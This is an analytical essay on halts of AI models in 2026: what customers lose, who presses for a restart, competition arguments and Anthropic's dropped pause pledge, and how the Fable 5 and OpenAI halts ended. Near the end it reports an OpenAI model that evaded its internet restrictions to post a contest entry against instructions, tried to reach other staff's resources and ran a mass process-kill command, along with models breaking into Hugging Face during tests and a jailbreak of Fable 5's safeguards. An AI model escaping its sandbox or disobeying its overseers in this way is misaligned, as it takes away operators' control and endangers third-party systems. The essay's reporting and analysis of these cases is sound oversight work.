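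ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy's ban began, and few companies had built their work around it. Customers now depend on AI models far more, but they also have many more models to choose from, usually including an older one from the same developer. Customers could get around the Italian ban by hiding their location, but this wouldn't work in a halt today because the developer would have switched the model off everywhere.

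The 6.4% is also an average over all GitHub users in the sample, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the sample had relied on it (an invented share), their average loss would be about 26%. A company that uses a model for most of its coding is therefore likely to lose more than the Italian average.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms. It also found that the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares widened, particularly for firms that few analysts followed.

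### Outages of a few hours

Customers feel the loss of a model quickly, even in an ordinary outage. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found a significant drop in US share trading volume during eight ChatGPT outages, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, between February and August 2023. Their university has published two different figures for the drop, roughly 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He (2026) estimates that small private investors' trading fell by 5.6% in volume and 6.3% in number of trades.

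Chong reports that trading did not fall markedly until about half an hour after a ChatGPT outage began. This suggests investors were using ChatGPT to digest news before deciding what to buy, and could keep trading for a while on what they had already read. The drop was also larger for companies that had just published news.

Wu's registry allows a similar test for software. Wu paired it with records from the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger on which people run automated trading programs. The ledger shows when an account releases a new program and when an existing program makes a trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% the day after, and 123% the day after that. Existing programs kept making the most common kind of trade at their normal rate.

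Wu interprets the final rise as delayed work catching up. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the margin of error for that day includes no change. Across the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so on these figures customers had not made up all the lost work by the end. Wu also can't see which account holders use AI tools, so the inference depends on timing and on the same people's releases of other software not falling significantly.

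These results can't simply be multiplied by the number of days in a halt. During an outage, people expect the service back within hours and often wait. In a long halt, they have time to rewrite prompts, relearn a task or buy from someone else, so customers' daily losses may shrink while the developer's grow. An outage may also take down every model a developer offers, whereas a halt can leave the older ones running. Lee reports Cheng's view that a single tool's failure would not shut down financial markets, because large institutions usually have several.

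Still, Wu's figures show a distinction that applies to halts of any length. Customers who pay the same developer the same amount each month may lose different things. One that uses AI to build software loses new products and repairs, and the effects of a single lost working day can last for several more. If a customer's software calls the model every time it runs, the customer loses the service itself.

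### Skills that customers stop practising

The longer some customers use a model, the less able they are to do its tasks unaided, because they get less practice. This skill decay happens while the tool is working, so a halt doesn't cause it, but it increases what customers lose on each day of a halt. They may not discover how much skill they have lost until the tool is unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. They analysed 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without the system in the three months before or after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that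 can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before the system arrived and 22.4% of those afterwards.

That is a fall of about a fifth within three months, among experienced doctors. But the study was observational, and the later patients or the doctors' workload may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The AI also only recognises images. The result makes rapid skill decay plausible for people who use language models, but it doesn't give a rate for them.

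Experiments on programming mostly measure whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored around 50% on a quiz afterwards, against about 65% for those without it, according to The Decoder. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on tasks of roughly 25 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance.

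How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reported that participants who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The experiment was also small and tested people right after they first saw the material, so it can't show what happens to a programmer with ten years' experience who stops writing code by hand.

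AI improved learning in a different experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI scored higher on a test they then took without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them. The programmers showed the same split, although AI reduced their learning on average.

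There is also some evidence from the workplace. Wu cites a finding that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when the assistant was down. The gain was concentrated among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. They could see how customers responded to each suggestion and still had to conduct the conversation themselves, so they got much more practice than someone who approves finished code without reading it.

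Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that existing measurements can't determine whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Usage records show which tasks people do with AI, but not what they could do alone, and the experiments that do test people alone cover narrow groups. A company can learn more about its own staff than researchers can about the whole population by timing a team as it does a normal day's work without the tool. Employees hired after the company adopted the tool are probably most at risk, since they may never have learned to do the work without it.

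### Whether a halt would bring skills back

The Italian ban offers little evidence that a halt restores lost skills, though in principle it could by forcing people to practise. If programmers had been regaining old skills, their productivity should have improved steadily during the ban, but after two better weeks it dropped again in the fourth. Bonabi and colleagues also found that users took up new programming languages 8.4% less often during the ban. The estimate is only weakly significant, but it suggests that losing the tool made learning harder for some people. By contrast, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a brief improvement among less experienced users, although it came within two days, too soon for anyone to have relearned much.

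Most halts would not give customers practice at working without AI. When Fable 5 went offline, customers still had older, weaker Claude models that could write code, draft letters and summarise documents, so few had to work without an assistant. Only a halt that covered every comparable model would force people to work unaided, and they would have deadlines to meet and nobody free to teach them. A company that wants to preserve a skill would do better to schedule regular practice while the tool is available.

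### When losing the service is itself dangerous

For some customers, a halt creates safety risks of its own, and the Polish figures show how this could happen in medicine. If the decline in detection was real and the hospitals then lost their AI system, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000 than before the system arrived. Patients would be worse off than if the hospitals had never bought it, at least until the doctors regained their skill.

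Letting essential users such as hospitals keep their access is safe only when the fault lies outside what they use the model for. In the scenario that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, someone misused the model to design a pathogen, so leaving safety-critical customers connected made sense. If a model has instead given wrong drug doses, hospitals should be the first customers to lose access.

In cyber defence, attackers and defenders often want the same abilities. Steptoe reports that a group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos urged the US administration to lift the controls on Fable 5, arguing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Defenders did lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, but so did attackers. The overall effect on security depends on what each side can use instead.

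Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws. If that was right, the halt did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also have used another model to find those flaws. The defenders' complaint is strongest for tasks that only Fable 5 could do well, which are also the tasks for which its misuse would have been most dangerous.

Other users are attached to a model as a companion. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the choices in ChatGPT, and many users protested. Some missed its writing style or had built routines around it, and others described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get it back, and they soon did.

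OpenAI withdrew the model for product reasons rather than safety reasons, so the company could restore it without first proving that anything was fixed. The model still worked, and companies that used it through OpenAI's programming interface had never lost access. The episode shows that users can get a withdrawal reversed within days when the developer has no safety reason to resist.

A safety halt of a companion model would be much harder to handle. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Users may be attached to a model for the same warmth that safety reviewers are trying to reduce. Restoring the model unchanged would bring back the fault, but a corrected version might still feel like a loss to them. A sudden withdrawal can also distress people who rely on the model for emotional support, so the developer has to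 consider both that harm and the one that led to the halt.

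## Who presses for a restart

When ChatGPT users complained publicly about losing GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it. Most pressure for a restart is harder to see. Usually only the chief executive, some senior staff and the board can end a halt, and the pressure works by changing what they expect to lose if they wait.

### How pressure reaches the people who decide

Rivals exert pressure indirectly. When they release a better model, customers try it, and the halted developer's managers see the effect on sales. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, recounts that Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products to the response. Qi adds that, according to industry sources, employees asked for more time before releases and managers overruled them.

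A developer can hold back a model despite pressure from competitors and investors, at least briefly. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for more tests, a decision he later called painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

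Shareholders can't order a restart, but they can vote on directors and sell their shares. Selling lowers the value of the shares a company uses to pay staff and raise money. Anthropic's shareholders have less legal power than most, so they influence the company mainly through the share price. Its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside those of other affected people and the company's public purpose, and a trust whose members should have no financial stake has authority over some board seats, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

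Cloud companies rent computing to developers, resell their models and often finance them. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, describes the arrangement in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* as lending to one's own customer, sometimes with the chips as collateral. A lender can put more direct pressure on a company than a shareholder can. Many corporate loans let the lender demand repayment if the borrower's income falls below a set level, so a developer close to that level would have a deadline for restoring income that is unrelated to its safety review. Anthropic's cash makes this unlikely for Anthropic. Cloud companies' interest in a restart is also mixed. They lose commission during a halt but can sell the customer a rival model, and a report by Amazon's researchers led to the order against Fable 5.

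A customer that supplies several per cent of a developer's revenue can call the chief executive to ask for a restart. Rolfes thinks Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its clients' work that leaving would be almost impossible. If Anthropic succeeds, fewer customers will leave during a halt, but those who stay will lose more each day and complain more forcefully.

Governments may want a capability for defence, for economic growth or to stay ahead of another country. They can also make caution politically risky for developers. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that suited the company. Albergotti thought Clark's concerns were sincere. A developer that expects such accusations will see less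 benefit in halting voluntarily. However, the clearest government intervention of 2026, the order against Fable 5, forced a halt.

Staff paid in shares feel pressure to restart even when nobody urges them to. A hypothetical employee with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have gained $326,000 on paper between the share price's low on 25 November 2026 and the close on 30 November. The founders together received nearly $2 billion in the company's stock market listing, according to a UNN headline. Some of the people who judge whether a repair is good enough therefore stand to gain or lose money from the decision. This doesn't always favour a quick restart, because a second serious incident could cost them far more than another week of waiting.

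### Pressure for a longer halt

If a developer restarts a system and it causes harm, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care. Internal messages showing that it cut the safety review short would be damaging evidence. Amodei wants to keep this liability even for companies that comply with AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* agrees, but argues that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost other people more than that.

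Reputation also gives a developer a reason to wait. Rolfes lists the ways an incident can hurt Anthropic's investors, including legal claims, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers, and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Amodei says the brand helps with hiring too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

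Employees can also press for a longer halt, or for no release at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some researchers thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was keeping future frontier models for internal use. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

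OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mills's report is good evidence that staff at both companies disagree about releases, but it doesn't show how common each view is. The fear about profits is a prediction about executives, and Mills gives no example of a safety decision that they reversed for money. Her sources are understandably anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check.

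Their complaints still reached politicians. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A developer that restarts too soon and has another incident makes such laws more likely.

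### The argument from competition

Managers who want to restart can give a reason that sounds better than lost sales. It runs as follows:

1. If we stop, other developers will go on.
2. The others are less careful than we are.
3. So stopping makes the world no safer.

Some evidence suggests that rivals keep releasing models when one developer holds back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was holding back training, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. But developers also respond to one another's safety commitments. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then made the same promise, although thezvi reports that neither has given the full access it described. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide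 limits on development.

Very few companies can build a frontier model, so each one affects how hard the others must compete. Its releases attract investors and show competitors what is possible. A developer that assumes its absence would change nothing is probably underestimating its influence. That assumption is close to true for a halt of two or three weeks, though, because rivals will mostly carry on as before.

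The same worry is stronger about rivals in China, because American law can't slow them. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. By that estimate, an 18-day halt to all American development would use up 5% to 10% of the lead, and a halt at one company would use up less. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger.

Developers can't all be right that their competitors are less careful, and the record of 2026 makes that belief hard to defend. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at four leading developers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's into three organisations, Meta's into another company and Google's into three. These counts don't rank the companies, because a developer that searches harder finds more incidents. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its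 own after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

A developer that cuts its safety review short to stay ahead of careless rivals also weakens this premise, because finishing the review is part of being careful and skipping it makes the developer more like them. In an essay on principles for the AI race, Saunders recommends rules that limit the damage if the person following them has misjudged the situation, since a race to build a dangerous technology first may turn out to be a "hubristic self-delusion".

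Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for a model with a known fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the faulty model causes five serious harms per million tasks and the fallback model causes one. During the halt, 60% of tasks go to the fallback and 40% go to a rival's less safe model, which causes two. The halt cuts the average from five harms per million tasks to 1.4. It would fail to reduce harm only if the rival's model caused at least 11 per million, more than twice as many as the faulty one.

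People who deliberately misuse a model can switch to any other public model that does the same damage, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. But other companies' models don't reduce the harm when a developer's own agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did.

A more persuasive version of the argument concerns influence over several years. Amodei says that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top", and that it has less influence once it falls behind. If a careful developer lost its lead through repeated halts, the industry might become less safe. Amodei admits that staying in front also speeds everyone up. The AI commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, goes further and argues that a company known for its safety concerns makes building these systems seem acceptable for everybody by building them. Both effects are plausible, but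 nobody has measured either, so they are a weak reason to cut short a particular safety review.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted a version of this argument as company policy in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fell behind. The revised policy dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

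Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing, Qi reports. His argument depends on two claims: that rivals will keep advancing, and that a pause protects nobody while they do. The second claim can fail when the danger comes from a fault in the developer's own model, as the invented example above shows. It is more convincing for abilities that rivals will soon sell anyway.

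Critics had already objected to an earlier change in the same policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publishing those tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* questioned what such a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

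The same criticism applies more strongly to the pledge to pause. Outsiders wanted the pledge to hold when competition made pausing expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it when that happened. In the company's defence, a pledge that managers no longer intend to keep is worse than none, because governments and customers may rely on it. Anthropic also delayed training and releases later in the year without the old pledge, so it can still pause, but outsiders have less to hold it to.

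### Release timing as a game

Qi, an economist's model-builder in approach, describes the same problem mathematically. The paper is a preliminary preprint without peer review, and it concerns first releases, but the incentives it describes also bear on restarts. Two firms each develop a model and choose when to release it. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The harm that a model does to society falls as its quality rises. Whoever releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half. Money earned later is worth less, at a discount rate r. A firm that releases at time t therefore earns:

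payoff = e^(−rt) × value of the model's quality at time t × market share

Suppose both firms plan to release on the same day and split the market equally. In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets a share α of 70%, so either firm could raise its share from 50% to 70% by releasing a moment earlier, with a model that is almost as good. The other firm can do the same, so the planned date keeps getting earlier until releasing a poor model first earns as much as releasing a good one second. Neither firm takes the harm to society into account.

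The table gives the results of the example. Quality approaches a maximum of 100%, and harm is the square of the shortfall from that maximum, so a model with zero quality has a harm of 1. Time is in the example's own units, which don't correspond to months.

| Who sets the date | Release time | Quality at release | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 0.38 | 32% | 0.47 |
| One firm with no rival | 2.40 | 91% | 0.01 |
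| A planner who counts the harm | 2.64 | 93% | 0.01 |

Competition causes most of the haste in this example. A firm with no rival ignores the harm but still waits almost as long as the planner would, because a better model sells for more. Qi also finds that firms release earlier as their number grows. Promises to wait have no effect if firms can break them freely, but if rivals can observe and punish a breach, both firms can wait until about 2.40. Anthropic's old pledge was closer to a promise that a firm can break freely, since the company could rewrite it by itself.

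Qi argues that compulsory delays make models worse if a firm must declare its model finished, stop improving it and wait a fixed time before release. Qi expects each firm to make its declaration earlier by the length of the wait, to release on the same date as before. With a wait of 0.19, a firm would stop improving its model at time 0.19 instead of 0.38. Quality at release would fall from 32% to 17%, and the harm score would rise from 0.47 to 0.68. Qi accepts that this wouldn't happen if firms could keep improving their models during the wait.

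The proof of this claim appears to contain a mistake. The wait postpones income for both the leader and the follower, so it multiplies both sides of the equation that sets the date by the same number. That number cancels out, leaving the solution unchanged. By Qi's formulas, the firms would still freeze their models at 0.38 and would release them at 0.57. The wait would then give outsiders time to examine the models without changing their quality.

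A compulsory delay could still backfire if something outside the race fixed the release date. Firms might need to launch before a large customer chooses its supplier for the year, or before a foreign rival that is exempt from the rule. They would then have to freeze their models earlier. So the outcome Qi warns of is a real possibility, but the preprint doesn't show that it usually happens.

The assumption that better models are safer is also doubtful. Longer development may remove faults, but it can also add dangerous abilities, and the models that developers withheld in 2026 were among their most capable. Qi cites four major releases in November 2025 as a sign that firms race each other to a common date. But the releases could also have clustered because firms received new chips at about the same time or wanted to launch before the end of the year.

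Developers are most clearly in a race to restart when one flaw takes several of them offline together. Each would then gain by returning first, and so would be tempted to finish its safety review a little before the others. If only one developer halts, its rivals are already serving the market, so it cannot gain by returning first.

### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' wider duties could conflict with financial performance and reduce the value of the shares. These warnings show that Anthropic sees a conflict between safety and profit, but not that the conflict has changed a decision, since companies list every risk they can think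 of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The sale raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. The Russian magazine Profil reported that they fell below $83 on 24 November and to $73.85 the next day. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* attributes the fall to concerns about AI spending and future profits. Investors may have been reacting to Mills's article about worried staff, which appeared on 24 November, but the shares had already lost most of their early gain by the second day of trading.

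In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. No incident caused the delay, so it is useful here only for comparison, as a case of a developer slowing down by choice with no fault to repair and no customers waiting for a service to return.

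Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes other measures that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced along with the delay to pretraining. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. For 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes the next generation more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security research once they have judged it safe enough for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps to build its successor. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry, which a government body could extend.

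The six-week delay may cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion, assuming, as before, that the next model would earn an extra $29 million a day and that rivals keep to their schedules. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei says will recover some of the lost time but far from all of it. Investors didn't appear to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value, more than 200 times the estimated cost.

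The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors rewarded the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, probably the same one, so much of the news was old. Amodei also wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own programs, and Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors may have been buying Anthropic's shares for that reason. The price had also swung widely all week. At most, the rise suggests that a developer that looks profitable can announce a six-week training delay without an immediate collapse in its share price. It is weak evidence of how investors would respond if a flagship product went offline with no return date.

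UNN interprets the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models quickly. That is an inference, and competition could also explain the gap. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals unless the law makes them wait too. Even a chief executive with no shareholders could therefore choose 14 days for his own company and ask for 90 for the industry. Amodei also describes the 14 days as a trial that Anthropic may extend. Evidence that a large investor had objected to a longer wait, or that directors had shortened one for financial reasons, would support UNN's reading, but the coverage of the listing offers none.

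Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models is a better case for studying commercial pressure. Amodei wrote that holding back models inside the company and from customers had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. But *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. The company therefore had new products on sale when it announced the pause. The cost of the pause will rise as those models age and rivals release better ones, giving shareholders more reason to object than they had on 30 November.

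## How the halts of 2026 ended

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had commercial reasons to resume quickly. Judging whether those reasons affected the date of any restart requires knowing what the developer was waiting for, whether it got it, and whether anyone outside the company checked. The two companies have published enough to answer some of these questions for most of their halts, although much of the evidence is self-reported.

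### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with the strictest protections it had ever used. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the order to cut off foreign nationals came at 5:23 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after both models were released. By Monday, Anthropic's staff were in Washington to negotiate.

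According to Thezvi, government officials phoned Amodei about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported, and felt he didn't take it seriously enough because he explained why he saw no need to switch the model off. They then said that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Thezvi, writing on the seventh day of the halt, thought such a fix was impossible because securing software and attacking it require much the same skills. Thezvi argued that Anthropic could therefore either stop blocking requests that draw on those skills or remove much of the model's ability to write code. Thezvi put the chance of a return by 1 July at slightly below 50%.

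Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government accepted Anthropic's new classifier. So thezvi was wrong that no fix would satisfy officials, but partly right about the drawbacks, since the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Its success rate of over 99% applies to one known technique and gives little information about variations on it. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

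The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

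Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- Officials will get early access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff on hand during the tests.

- Anthropic will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat reports before publishing them.

- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a "significant compute allocation".

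- It will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

These measures address future models and faults rather than the fault that Amazon found. Anthropic also presents them partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation, so it isn't clear how far they were a condition of the return. They leave less computing capacity for customers even after the halt, because some of it goes to government testers.

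### Whether the June order was justified

Anthropic's main evidence against the order is a comparison it ran during the halt. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one of those flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from the cheapest line of Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards had been blocking as a precaution.

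The company adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and new safeguards favourably. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards already in place on 12 June.

The government's first step is still defensible. Officials had a report that somebody had bypassed the safeguards of one of the world's most capable models within days of its release, and they could not yet know how much more the method could get the model to do. The chief executive who knew the most about the model also had the most to lose from withdrawing it. A precautionary halt makes sense in that situation, at least until someone finds out whether weaker models can do the same things.

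But that question should take a few days to answer, and the halt lasted 18. The rest of the time went to building and testing the classifier and to negotiating, and neither side has published how long each took. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, attackers could use other sources for almost everything the halt denied them, and the later part of the halt protected few people. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

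*Fable's Return and Fallout* criticises the process more than the decision. It argues that when governments intervene, they should do so predictably, so that companies know what standard to meet. The article discloses that one of its contributors sits on Amazon's board. It also notes that in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This history gives some reason to suspect that officials were less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another developer, but it doesn't show that the dispute caused the order.

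A few weeks later, the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July. A check before release delays sales, but it avoids most of the disruption of a withdrawal because no customer has built anything on the model yet.

Money probably influenced the terms of Fable 5's return more than its date. An 18-day halt of a flagship model could plausibly cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. To get the model back, as any company under a government order would, Anthropic trained a classifier to block behaviour it believed was harmless and accepted that paying customers would see more refusals. By its own analysis, it had little safety reason to do this. The government still decided when the model returned.

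Commercial pressure continued after Fable 5 returned. Within days, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding. Others objected that it would soon cost extra. Anthropic promised to make the classifier better at recognising legitimate requests, and kept the model in paid subscriptions until 12 July, five days longer than planned.

### OpenAI's long-task model

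The model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and could work by itself for very long periods. That persistence also caused the trouble. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI's staff had told the model to report only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit a public entry. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have kept it off the internet.

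OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The consequences were trivial, but if the entry had revealed a commercially valuable discovery, OpenAI would have given it to its rivals, and no halt could have undone that.

OpenAI restored limited access after the repairs and the replay test described earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model may not attempt the same bad action twice, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong doesn't always mean that a safeguard worked. Still, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had.

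OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but not all the examples are reassuring. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but did no damage because the command timed out. A stricter reviewer might have graded that case by what the command would have done if it had finished.

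One of the repairs does seem to address a cause. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long sessions. It trained this model to remember them better and found that it then kept to its limits for longer. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in that time. The company does not give dates for the withdrawal or the return, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the halt lasted.

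Only OpenAI's own researchers had been using this model and wanted it back. No customer had access, and there is no sign that revenue affected the timing of its return. As with Fable 5, pressure to make the model more convenient to use came after it returned. OpenAI says that its first safeguards were deliberately cautious and that it has been adjusting them to interrupt people less, "without weakening the safeguards". It has published no figures that would let anyone check whether the safeguards have weakened.

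### The pauses after Hugging Face

One day after publishing that account of a successful repair, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. The main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The break-in shows that repairing one model's safeguards left other parts of the company's research exposed. It doesn't disprove OpenAI's earlier account, because the circumstances differed and the model was not necessarily the same one. Fortune reported that the models had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

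OpenAI halted several kinds of work for different lengths of time. In its research clusters, it first stopped all work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower and safer way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

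OpenAI said that before resuming it wanted to strengthen the isolation of jobs that run model-written code, so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. It also attacked its own defences to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and extended its monitoring. Before the largest training run, it wanted to do smaller ones to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would act as intended. It moved safety research to the new systems before other work.

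These are sensible conditions, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met them, because the company did not publish how much evidence of good behaviour was enough or which test result would have kept the largest run on hold. It could therefore lower the requirement under pressure, or raise it, without outsiders noticing.

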